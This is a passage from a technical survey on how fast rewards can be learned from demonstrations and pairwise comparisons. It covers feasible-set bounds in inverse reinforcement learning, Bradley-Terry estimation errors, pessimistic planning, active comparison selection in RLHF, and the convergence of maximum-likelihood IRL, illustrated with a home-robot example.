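Many algorithms, including Abbeel and Ng's, let the reward depend only on the state, which leaves fewer rewards to consider. The Lipschitz theorem fails for such rewards, as a two-step example from the same paper shows.

Suppose a robot can approach its dock nose first, which succeeds 50.5% of the time, or tail first, which succeeds 50%. The expert goes nose first. A state-only reward can depend on whether the robot ends up docked but not on how it approached. Nose first is therefore optimal exactly when the reward for being docked is at least as high as the reward for being undocked.

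Now suppose the learner estimates the success rate of the nose-first approach at 49.5%. The total error in the probabilities is 0.02, but the expert now appears to choose the approach that fails more often, so being undocked must be worth at least as much as being docked. A true reward of 1 for docked and $-1$ for undocked is no longer feasible. The nearest reward in the estimated set gives both states 0, which is a distance of 1 from the true reward. Moving both probabilities closer to 50% can make the transition error as small as one likes, but the distance remains 1.

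Without the restriction, the reward could depend on the action, and the same small error would do little harm. The learner could keep the values of 1 and $-1$ and add a bonus of 0.01 for approaching nose first, which is just enough to make the expert's choice optimal under the mistaken probabilities.

More data will resolve any particular case. After 40,000 nose-first attempts, the standard error is a quarter of a percentage point, and the estimate will probably fall on the correct side of 50%. But a smaller difference between the approaches would need more attempts, so no single sample size works for every problem. The same problem arises in the paper when the reward must be identical at every step, where the set can jump by at least 1/4.

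How much this matters depends on how the learned reward is used. Choosing the wrong approach to the dock lowers the true return by only 0.01, so a guarantee about return, such as Abbeel and Ng's, can hold even when a guarantee about the reward set fails. The wrong sign would matter much more if the robot could later avoid the dock altogether.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Few learners can put a robot in any state and ask an expert what to do next, and often they have only a log. In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) study episodes recorded under some behaviour policy, with expert feedback at each step. The feedback is either the action the expert would take or a yes or no on whether the expert might have taken the recorded action.

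A log says little about places the behaviour policy seldom visited, so accuracy at every state is too much to ask. Zhao and colleagues instead choose an evaluation policy and control the error in its value, averaged over the states it visits. They compare rewards in pairs. Each choice of value function and losses produces one reward under the true transitions and another under the estimated ones, and the error must be at most $\varepsilon$ for every such pair. Up to logarithms, and for small $\varepsilon$, the number of episodes that suffices is

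$$\frac{H^4S^2C^\star}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C^\star$ measures coverage. It is the average ratio between how often the evaluation policy visits a state and action and how often the log does. If the log consists of the expert's own episodes and the expert's policy is also the one under evaluation, $C^\star$ is 1 and a factor of $H$ drops out. In the running example that still leaves a billion episodes for an error of 0.1 in the return, or ten million for an error of 1.

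The algorithm uses pessimism. From each estimated reward it subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the log contains more visits to that state and action, so that with high probability the estimate $\hat r$ never exceeds its true counterpart $r$. Let $\pi^*$ be optimal under $r$ and serve as the evaluation policy, and let $\hat\pi$ be optimal under $\hat r$. Then

$$J(\hat\pi;r)\ \ge\ J(\hat\pi;\hat r)\ \ge\ J(\pi^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ J(\pi^*;r)-\varepsilon.$$

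The first step holds because $\hat r$ is never too high, the second because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for $\hat r$, and the third because the value error is at most $\varepsilon$. So planning with the estimate loses at most $\varepsilon$. But this bound compares the estimate with the reward that has the same value function and losses, and the log does not determine which value function and losses are the owner's.

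Zhao and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning from logged data, because the rates are similar apart from the factor that covers all rewards at once. Their lower bound, of order $H^2SC^\star\min\{S,A\}/\varepsilon^2$, supports this best when there are at least as many actions as states. In the running example of 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, it is 2,500 times smaller than the upper bound. They also analyse a learner that explores for itself, where the number of actions replaces $C^\star$. That theorem requires $\varepsilon\le H^{-9}(SA)^{-6}$, about $2\times10^{-25}$ in the example, so it describes how the problem scales in the limit and has no bearing on any experiment.

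Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, object to Zhao and colleagues' definition of a feasible reward, which must make the expert optimal in every state, including states the expert never reaches. They require only that the expert's policy have the highest return from the actual starting states. They point out that at least one such reward is easy to construct from the expert's actions alone, by giving 0 for those actions and $-1$ for all others.

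Finding all such rewards may be impossible, even with an infinite log. If nobody in the log goes behind the sofa, the learner can't determine where that route leads. So the paper aims to learn two other sets, one inside the feasible set and one containing it. The smaller set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal wherever the untried actions lead. The larger set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal for at least one possible outcome of those actions. These are the tightest inner and outer sets that the data can determine, and more data of the same kind will not close the gap between them.

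The learner has separate logs from a deterministic expert and from a behaviour policy that sometimes takes each of the expert's actions. The quantity controlled is again a Hausdorff distance, now for both sets, with errors weighted by how often the behaviour policy visits each state and action. The number of behaviour episodes grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and, in the worst case, as $H^4S^2A$. The number of expert demonstrations does not depend on $\varepsilon$ at all. Up to logarithmic factors it is

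$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-\rho_{\min})\big)},$$

where $\rho_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest state and action that the expert reaches at any step. If that probability is 1%, about 300 demonstrations are enough. They only have to show every situation the expert gets into, and after that, further accuracy comes from data about the environment.

A pessimistic version of the algorithm needs more data but ensures, with high probability, that the estimated inner set contains only feasible rewards and the estimated outer set contains all of them. Any reward from the inner set then makes the expert exactly optimal, even if the estimate is otherwise rough. Lazzati and colleagues also prove a negative result for logs of only a deterministic expert's behaviour, which contain no alternative actions.

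### Large state spaces and reward compatibility

All these rates grow with the number of states, so they are useless for a robot with a camera, which has too many possible states. Ordinary reinforcement learning can avoid this growth in a linear MDP, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) shows that this structure is not enough to avoid the growth when estimating the feasible set.

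Suppose a robot starts in a random one of a million rooms, turns left or right once, and stops. The reward may depend only on the direction, and turning right always earns 0. If the expert turns left in every room, any reward for left from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert turns right in one room and left in the others, both turns must be equally good, so only a reward of 0 for left is feasible. A learner that skips a room might miss the one where the expert turns right, so it must query the expert in all million to tell these cases apart. The linear structure constrains the environment but not the expert's policy.

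The jump in this example comes from a rule that treats a reward as either feasible or not. The paper replaces it with a graded measure, reward compatibility, based on how far the expert falls short of the best possible return under a candidate reward:

$$\mathcal C(r)=\max_\pi J(\pi;r)-J(\pi_E;r).$$

A value of zero means that $r$ is feasible. In the room with the rug, the expert takes the tiles for a return of 8.1. If the candidate penalty for the rug is 0.8, the rug route returns 8.2, so the shortfall is 0.1. With no penalty, the shortfall is 0.9. Neither candidate is feasible, but 0.8 is the smaller mistake. The measure doesn't distinguish between feasible rewards, so penalties of 3 and 30 both score zero.

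The learner now receives a candidate reward instead of trying to describe a whole set. It estimates $\mathcal C(r)$ and accepts the candidate if the estimate is below a threshold. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of $\mathcal C(r)$ for every candidate simultaneously. The learner estimates the expert's return from demonstrations and the best possible return from its own exploration. The table gives the rates up to logarithmic factors, using the running values and a tolerance of $\varepsilon=1$, which is 5% of the range of returns. The linear case uses $d=10$.

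| Setting | Expert demonstrations | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Finite states, all rewards | $H^3SA\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, about 1.2 million | $H^3SA\,(S+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, about 41 million |
| Finite states, a few candidate rewards | as above | $H^3SA\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, about 1.2 million |
| Linear MDP | $H^3d\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, about 30,000 | $H^5d\,(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, about 13 million |

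In the linear case, the bound does not depend on the number of states. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states, no algorithm can reduce the exploration by more than logarithmic and constant factors, so the new measure does not help in that case.

The demonstration counts are for the worst case, and a user with one candidate reward can need far fewer. The expert's return under that fixed reward is an average of numbers between $-10$ and 10. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 740 demonstrations are enough to estimate it to within 1 with 95% probability, regardless of the number of states. The learner would still have to find the best possible return, which may be harder.

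Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, extend the approach to fixed datasets with finitely many states. Their bound scales as $H^4\log(1/\delta)\,(S+\log(1/\delta))/(\varepsilon^2d_{\min})$, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero probability with which the data-gathering policy reaches any state-action pair. The bound becomes very large if the policy reaches some pair only once in a million episodes. They leave fixed datasets in linear MDPs to future work.

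### Noisy experts and dependent data

With a maximum-causal-entropy expert, the reward depends on the logarithm of each action's probability, so the learner has to estimate those probabilities as well as identify which actions the expert uses. Rare actions need the most data. With $\alpha=1$, after the expert has visited a state $n$ times, the standard error of $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ is roughly $\sqrt{(1-\pi_E)/(\pi_E\,n)}$. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1,900 expert visits to that state for an action with probability 5%, and about 19,900 for one with probability 0.5%.

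The visits also come in sequence, so a robot that spends an hour in one room produces thousands of records that carry little information about the rest of the building. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* accounts for this by modelling the demonstrations as one long Markov chain, in which each state depends on the previous state and action. Its method first estimates the expert's policy by penalised maximum likelihood, then uses a least-squares rule to select a single reward. The paper bounds the mean squared error of that reward, weighted by how often the expert visits each state and action.

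The rate depends on how rich the learner's policy class is, which the paper measures by the number of policies needed to approximate all the others. For smooth value functions, the paper derives explicit rates with neural networks. It also proves a lower bound for rewards with a fixed potential. When the transition probabilities are unknown, the bound has two more terms, one for approximating the transitions and one for stopping the computation after finitely many steps.

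The two-step method shows that learning a reward from a noisy expert can reduce to two standard prediction problems. Predicting the expert's action from the state is classification. The rest can be regression if the learner adopts the economists' convention and sets the reward of a reference action $a_0$ to zero in every state. The formula for the reward of a maximum-causal-entropy expert then becomes

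$$V(s)=-\alpha\log\pi_E(a_0\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\mid s,a_0\big].$$

The learner starts with any guess for $V$, predicts the value of the next state from the current state, updates $V$ and repeats. Each round multiplies the remaining error by $\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.9$, 44 rounds reduce it a hundredfold. The method needs only records of states, actions and next states, without a simulator or repeated searches for an optimal policy.

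The classifier and the regression then determine the rate, but their errors can accumulate over time. An error of $\eta$ in $\alpha\log\pi_E(a_0\mid s)$ can grow to $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ in $V$, which is ten times larger when $\gamma=0.9$. In the worst case, keeping the error in $V$ to 0.1 therefore requires keeping the error in the log-probability to 0.01. If the expert takes the reference action 5% of the time, this requires about 190,000 visits to each state, though a more common reference action would require far fewer.

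### Demonstrators who are not optimal

Human demonstrators often fall short of the optimum in ways that don't follow a simple noise model. Lazzati and colleagues handle this by assuming that the demonstrator's shortfall lies in a known range from $L$ to $U$. The learner estimates $\mathcal C(r)$ as before and compares it with this range, so the rates stay the same, but a different set of rewards remains when the data are unlimited.

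If a perfect expert takes the tiles, the rug penalty must be at least 0.9, but if the demonstrator may be up to 0.5 short of the optimum, any penalty of at least 0.4 is possible. An imperfect demonstrator can also provide an upper limit on the penalty, which the perfect expert's choice of the tiles does not. Suppose someone drives the robot over the rug and is known to lose between 2 and 2.5 by doing so. The loss is the rug penalty minus 0.9, so the penalty must be between 2.9 and 3.4.

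The range is hard to know because a person's shortfall depends on the reward that the learner is trying to find. Kim and colleagues' method uses only upper limits, and even loose ones can be informative when they come from people with different habits. If one person takes the tiles with a shortfall of at most 0.5 and another takes the rug with a shortfall of at most 2.5, the penalty must be between 0.4 and 3.4. If the second limit is wrongly set at 1, the upper end falls to 1.9, which excludes the true penalty of 3, and more demonstrations from the same two people will not correct the error.

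## How fast a reward learned from comparisons converges

In the bounds for demonstrations, the learner needed most of its data to learn where actions lead. It doesn't have to learn this in the one-step problems used to model RLHF for language models, so it only has to estimate a reward from a list of yes-or-no answers.

### The likelihood and the weighted norm

Suppose the reward is linear in $d$ known features, $r_\theta(s,a)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$. For comparison $i$, let $x_i$ be the features of the first option minus those of the second, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the person prefers the first option and 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $y_i=1$ has probability $\sigma(\theta^\top x_i)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic curve. Maximising the likelihood of all $n$ answers means minimising

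$$\ell(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[y_i\log\sigma(\theta^\top x_i)+(1-y_i)\log\sigma(-\theta^\top x_i)\Big].$$

The first and second derivatives are

$$\nabla\ell=\frac1n\sum_i\big(\sigma(\theta^\top x_i)-y_i\big)x_i,\qquad \nabla^2\ell=\frac1n\sum_i\sigma'(\theta^\top x_i)\,x_ix_i^\top.$$

The slope $\sigma'$ is always positive, so the loss is convex. At the true parameter $\theta^*$, each bracket in the gradient is a probability minus a random answer that has that probability, so the gradient is pure noise and shrinks as answers accumulate. The minimum of the loss must therefore lie near $\theta^*$, and the more sharply the loss curves, the nearer it must lie. Zhu and colleagues turn this into a bound. If $\gamma$ is the smallest slope that the permitted rewards allow, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

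$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}\le\frac C\gamma\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top,\quad \|v\|_\Sigma=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the uncentered covariance of the feature differences $x_i$, so $\|v\|_\Sigma$ is the root-mean-square of $v^\top x_i$ over the dataset. The bound therefore limits the typical error in predicted reward differences for comparisons like those already collected.

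With $d=10$, $\delta=0.05$ and $n=10{,}000$, the square root is 0.036. Suppose the options differ in some feature in only one of the 10,000 comparisons, and differ there by 1. Then $\Sigma$ has eigenvalue 0.0001 in the direction of that feature. If the whole error lies in that direction, the norm multiplies it by $\sqrt{0.0001}=0.01$, so the error itself can be 100 times larger than its norm, or up to 3.6 times $C/\gamma$. If comparisons involving that feature keep arriving at the same rate, reducing this limit to 0.036 times $C/\gamma$ takes a hundred million comparisons in total.

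*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) applies this lemma to two rewards learned from the same comparisons. The two labels on a comparison need not be independent, and splitting $\delta$ between the two estimates adds only $\log 2$ to the numerator.

### Why a wide range of rewards slows learning

The constant $1/\gamma$ can matter more than any term under the square root. The logistic curve is steepest when two options are equally good and flattens as the gap in reward between them grows, so the answers become more predictable and each new answer provides less information. The last column of the table gives the number of comparisons of a single pair needed to reduce the standard error of the estimated difference to 0.1.

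| Reward difference | Better option wins | Slope | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.20 | about 510 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | about 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | about 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | about 2.2 million |

Zhu and colleagues bound the features by a length $L$ and the parameters by a length $B$, so each reward lies between $-LB$ and $LB$. In their lemma they evaluate the slope at $LB$, but the proof requires the slope at $2LB$, because two rewards can differ by that much. For $LB=2.5$, the corrected constant is about ten times worse.

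The bound also overstates how many more comparisons are needed when reward differences are large. It divides the error by the slope $\gamma$, so the required number of comparisons grows with the square of $1/\gamma$, about 870-fold when the largest difference rises from 1 to 5. The table shows a 30-fold increase. A sharper lemma, which *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) takes from earlier work, agrees with the table and has no unspecified constant, but it includes an extra logarithm of $n$. For 10 features and 10,000 comparisons, it bounds the weighted error by about 0.2 if reward differences stay within 1, and by about 1.3 if they can reach 5.

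### An accurate estimate and a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues' counterexample to greedy planning relies on the difference between the weighted norm and the ordinary one. Suppose the robot can go to an old dock or a new one, either across the open floor or behind the sofa. Going behind the sofa reduces the reward by 1, and the new dock gives 0.1 more reward than the old one.

| Option | Behind the sofa | New dock | True reward |
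|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | $-0.9$ |
| B | yes | no | $-1$ |
| C | no | no | 0 |
| D | no | yes | 0.1 |

The log has $n-1$ comparisons of A with B and a single comparison of B with C, which B wins 27% of the time. When B wins, maximum likelihood normally makes the sofa's weight positive, so A outranks D and B outranks C, and the greedy robot goes behind the sofa and loses at least 1. Further comparisons of A with B refine the estimated value of the new dock but do not change the sofa's weight, so the expected loss stays above 0.25 for every $n$. The theorem's bound is only 0.1 because its proof uses cruder estimates. The weighted error still goes to zero, as guaranteed, because the norm gives the sofa a weight of only $1/n$.

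The pessimistic estimator keeps the same $\hat\theta$ but treats every $\theta$ within the lemma's error bound, whose radius we can call $f$, as plausible. A policy's lowest plausible value is then

$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi-v)-f\,\sqrt{(\bar\phi_\pi-v)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)}.$$

Here $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the policy's average feature vector. The small number $\lambda$ keeps the inverse finite when the data miss some direction entirely, and it slightly enlarges $f$. The reference vector $v$ is included because comparisons only provide information about differences between options. Without $v$, a feature that all options share could incur a very large penalty even though it has no effect on the choice.

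Option C is the reference, so its score is 0. Whenever the error bound holds, no option's score exceeds its true reward, so A and B score below zero and the robot avoids the sofa route. It may choose C at first, for a loss of 0.1. D's penalty shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, and once the penalty falls below the estimated value of the new dock, the robot chooses D. Zhu and colleagues simulated this example 100 times at each of several sample sizes from 10 to 500. The estimate converged in the weighted norm, but the greedy policy did not improve, while the pessimistic policy's loss went towards zero.

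In general the loss is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\big\|\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-v\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$$

when $\Sigma$ is invertible. The last factor measures coverage, and only the best policy $\pi^*$ has to be well covered. If that factor can be as large as $\Lambda$, no method can guarantee a loss below the order of $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, so pessimism achieves the best possible rate in $d$ and $n$.

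Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly implementable for a neural network, and suggest that a common practice in RLHF has a similar effect. Developers usually penalise the trained policy for its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy $\pi_0$. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves that with this penalty, weighted by $1/\eta$, a policy that uses the estimated reward without adjusting for uncertainty is good enough. The best policy then has the form $\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta r(s,a)}$, and for rewards between 0 and 1 it can't make any response more than $e^\eta$ times as likely as the reference does. With a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

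This doesn't contradict the counterexample, because the target is now the best policy for the penalised objective. If the reference policy picks evenly among the four options and $\eta=1$, even this target policy goes behind the sofa 27% of the time. Data that cover it must include the sofa route, which rules out a log with only one comparison involving that route. A larger $\eta$ brings the target closer to the best unpenalised policy, but the online version of the bound grows as $e^\eta$, which is about 22,000 at $\eta=10$.

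### Rankings and whole trajectories

Annotators often rank several responses at once. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking of $K$ responses as a series of choices. The annotator first picks a response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward, then picks from the rest in the same way until all are ranked. The learner can maximise the likelihood of the full ranking, or split it into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and treat them as separate comparisons, as the developers of the language model InstructGPT did.

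Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge, but their bounds don't reliably show which is better. The bound for the full likelihood has an extra factor of $K^2$, or 81 for nine options, which they attribute to a loose analysis. They also prove that the full likelihood has the smaller variance as $n$ grows. In their simulations with three features, the full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for nine options than for four.

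Neither bound shows that longer rankings help. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) proves a bound that improves with longer rankings, for a learner that chooses which options to show. After $T$ rounds of $K$ options, the learned policy's loss is at most of order $d/\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithms, with no exponential dependence on the size of the parameters. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation that people compare at most seven options, and going from two options to seven cuts this bound by 47%. The paper's lower bound of $d/(K\sqrt T)$ means a larger gain may be possible. Both bounds are in terms of rounds, though, and a person takes longer to rank seven options than to compare two.

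A demonstration is an extreme case of the same model if transitions are deterministic and the expert picks each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The demonstration is then the expert's first choice among all possible trajectories. Zhu and colleagues' error bound for this case grows with the number of trajectories, which is about a million for ten steps with four actions each.

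When people compare two trajectories, $x_i$ becomes the difference between their summed features and the same proof applies. The difficulty is that returns have a wider range than single-step rewards. If rewards at a single step can differ by 1, returns over ten steps can differ by 10, which is the last row of the table of slopes. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for the resulting policy also assumes known transition probabilities. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) drops this assumption by also using the $2n$ trajectories in the $n$ comparisons to evaluate policies, but its constants still depend on the smallest slope over the whole range of returns.

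Coverage of whole trajectories is another demanding requirement. Suppose a task has ten steps with four actions each, and the actions do not affect the next state. A random policy takes any given action at any given step a quarter of the time, but produces any given ten-step sequence only about once in a million episodes. Most earlier bounds for methods that learn a policy directly from comparisons depend on coverage of whole trajectories, which in this example is a factor of about a million. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves a bound that depends only on coverage of states and actions, which here is a factor of 4. When the learner can collect its own data, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm with the same sample complexity guarantee for trajectory comparisons as for numerical scores of whole trajectories.

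### Choosing which comparisons to collect

The sofa example goes wrong because too few questions were about the sofa. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking next about the pair with the largest $x^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}x$, the pair whose difference the earlier questions covered worst. That rule would keep selecting the sofa route for comparison, and the greedy policy's loss would then go to zero.

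With rankings, the number of possible questions becomes a problem, since 100 responses contain 3.9 million sets of four. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) looks for the D-optimal design, the mix of questions that minimizes the volume of the region of plausible parameters. Its algorithm searches random subsets of the candidates instead of all of them. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) has a narrower goal, to find the correct winner of every pair in a given set, and proves that its algorithm finds all of them with probability at least $1-\delta$. The length of the algorithm's warm-up phase is inversely proportional to the smallest slope, so the phase is 30 times longer if the largest reward difference is 5 instead of 1. The algorithm also takes this slope as an input, although the slope depends on the reward it is supposed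 to learn.

Choosing which comparisons to label changes the distribution of the data, which is harmless if the Bradley-Terry model holds for every pair. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that it can be harmful when a language model supplies the labels, because the language model's errors may cancel out over ordinary comparisons but not over the selected ones.

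Choosing comparisons well can also remove the exponential dependence on the reward range. Suppose two responses have rewards of 5 and 6, and the learner compares each of them with a poor response whose reward is 0. They win 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and the learner needs about 2,000 comparisons per response for the gap between these rates to reach two standard errors. Comparing the two good responses with each other takes about 15. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that many online methods need too many comparisons because they draw one response from the current policy and the other from a much weaker reference.

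In each stage, the SE-POPO algorithm holds an opponent policy fixed and trains another policy to beat it, with a bonus for responses that might win often. The trained policy then becomes the next opponent. Against a weak opponent, each stage gains at least a constant amount of reward, so the opponent gets close to the best policy after a number of stages proportional to the reward range $R$. Once it is close, the logistic curve is steep, and a small shortfall in win rate implies a small shortfall in reward. The total number of samples is of order $dR^7/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors and the log of the number of candidate rewards.

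Ignoring other factors, $R^7$ improves on $e^R$ only when $R$ exceeds about 21, at which point the worst response would beat the best about once in two billion comparisons. The theorem also assumes that the true reward belongs to a known class. Its main version assumes that the win probability is linear in known features, a restriction that Chen and colleagues relax in an appendix.

The SE-POPO experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model as the judge. SE-POPO's final win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3%, against 73.0% for the best earlier exploration method and 72.4% for a method without deliberate exploration. A separate test of the sampling argument showed a somewhat larger effect. After the third round, the model beat its starting point 91.2% of the time when both responses came from the current policy, and 89.4% when one came from the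 initial policy.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) supports the diagnosis with lower bounds showing that existing optimism-based exploration methods can be inefficient. The paper's method has regret of order $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, where $\beta$ is a parameter of the method, and the regret depends only polynomially on every other quantity. With $\beta=1$ the order is $T^{2/3}$, which is slower than the usual $\sqrt T$. The proof covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses.

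By contrast, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* draws its second response from the reference policy and still achieves a regret of order $\log T$. This is possible because it assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so no response beats another more than 73% of the time. Its bound also includes the eluder dimension, which measures how long the learner can keep meeting comparisons it can't predict from earlier ones, and which can be large for complicated reward classes. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes the eluder dimension from the bound but still assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

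### Rewards that are not linear

Zhu and colleagues' main bound relies on fixed, known features, but developers usually train the whole network. For rewards that are nonlinear in the parameters, their bound has an extra term that depends on the reward's curvature and does not shrink with more data. They left open how to remove this term.

Measuring errors in the predictions instead of the parameters avoids that difficulty. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is close enough to the maximum. For a finite class of $N$ functions, the permitted gap is of order $\log(N/\delta)$. With a million functions and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 17, not much more than the 13 that $d+\log(1/\delta)$ gives for $d=10$ linear features. The class must still contain the true reward.

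Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, drop that requirement along with linearity and known features, and allow choice models other than Bradley-Terry, including some with ties. They assume instead that the reward is bounded and smooth, with a smoothness $\beta$ that roughly counts how many derivatives it has. The loss of the greedy policy then falls as

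$$n^{-\frac{\beta}{(d+2\beta)(3-2\alpha)}},$$

where $d$ is now the dimension of the network's input and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, describes how clearly people prefer the best option. For $d=10$, $\beta=2$ and no assumption about clarity ($\alpha=0$), the exponent is $1/21$, so halving the loss takes two million times as much data. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, it takes 128 times as much, compared with 4 times in the linear case. Language models have inputs with far more than ten dimensions, so smoothness alone can't explain why reward models learn from the amounts of data that developers actually collect.

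The role of $\alpha$ is consistent with the earlier finding that large reward differences slow learning. A wide gap between the best option and the next makes the size of the gap harder to estimate, but even a poor estimate will still pick the right option. In Luo and colleagues' bound, this benefit appears in the exponent, and the added difficulty of estimation appears in a constant that depends on the range of the reward.

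## Whether the training procedure converges

Most of the rates so far describe an ideal estimate, such as the reward that maximises a likelihood, which a program still has to find. This is easy when learning from comparisons with a reward that is linear in known features, because the loss is convex. Learning from demonstrations is harder, because to calculate how likely the expert's actions are under a candidate reward, the program must first solve a reinforcement-learning problem to find how an expert with that reward would behave.

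### A problem inside a problem

Take a maximum-causal-entropy expert with $\alpha=1$ and a reward $r_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The learner solves

$$\max_\theta\ L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t)+\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the entropy, or randomness, of the policy's choice. An outer loop adjusts $\theta$, and for each new $\theta$ an inner loop finds the policy $\pi_\theta$. The gradient for the outer loop is

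$$\nabla L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Suppose the rug penalty is the only unknown in the room with the rug. The derivative of $L$ with respect to the penalty is how often the model crosses the rug minus how often the expert does. The expert crosses it 11% of the time. With a penalty of zero, the model crosses it 71% of the time, so the derivative is 0.60 and the penalty rises. At a penalty of 3, the two frequencies match and the derivative is zero.

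In this example the inner loop is one line of arithmetic, but for a simulated walking robot it is a full training run, and the outer loop may need thousands of these runs.

### One policy step, one reward step

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, merge the two loops. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Compute the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action under the current reward and policy, including the entropy bonus.
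2. Replace the policy with one that picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$.
3. Draw one run from the demonstrations and one from the new policy.
4. Sum the discounted reward gradients along each run, subtract the policy's sum from the expert's, and move $\theta$ a small step in that direction.

In the room example, each run either crosses the rug or doesn't, so each update raises the penalty by one step, lowers it by one step, or leaves it unchanged.

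The gradient formula requires the best policy for the current reward, but the algorithm has only improved its old policy once, so the gradient may be inaccurate. The proof bounds the resulting error in the values. For a fixed reward, step 2 shrinks this error by a factor of $\gamma$, while each change of reward adds an error proportional to the size of the change. The total error therefore settles at no more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the error added per step, or ten times when $\gamma=0.9$. If the reward changes slowly enough, the policy stays close to the best one for the current reward.

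Moving slowly also delays the reward, so the step size is a compromise. For a run of $K$ rounds, Zeng and colleagues set it proportional to $1/\sqrt K$ and prove that

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb E\big[\|\nabla L(\theta_k)\|^2\big]=O\big(K^{-1/2}\big).$$

The bound applies to the average over the run, so the last reward function may be worse than an earlier one. Halving the squared gradient takes four times as many rounds, and halving the gradient itself takes sixteen times as many.

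### Stationary is not the same as best

A point with zero gradient is called stationary. It may be the best reward, a minor peak, or a flat stretch far below the best. Suppose a network computes the rug penalty from a weight $w$, and the penalty is zero for every negative $w$ and rises smoothly for positive $w$. If training starts at $w=-1$, small changes to $w$ have no effect, so the gradient is zero. The algorithm satisfies the theorem's guarantee from the first round, but the penalty stays at zero and the model keeps crossing the rug 71% of the time.

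A linear reward rules this out. For this expert $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, and the values cancel along a trajectory as they do in potential shaping, which leaves

$$L(\theta)=J(\pi_E;r_\theta)-\mathbb E\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big].$$

The first term is linear in the reward. In the second, $V_\theta$ is convex because it is the maximum over policies of functions that are each linear in the reward plus a constant. The difference between the two terms is therefore concave, so every stationary point is a global maximum. The difficulty with networks thus comes entirely from the mapping from weights to rewards. Even in the linear case, the maximum may not be unique, because shaping can change the reward without changing the likelihood.

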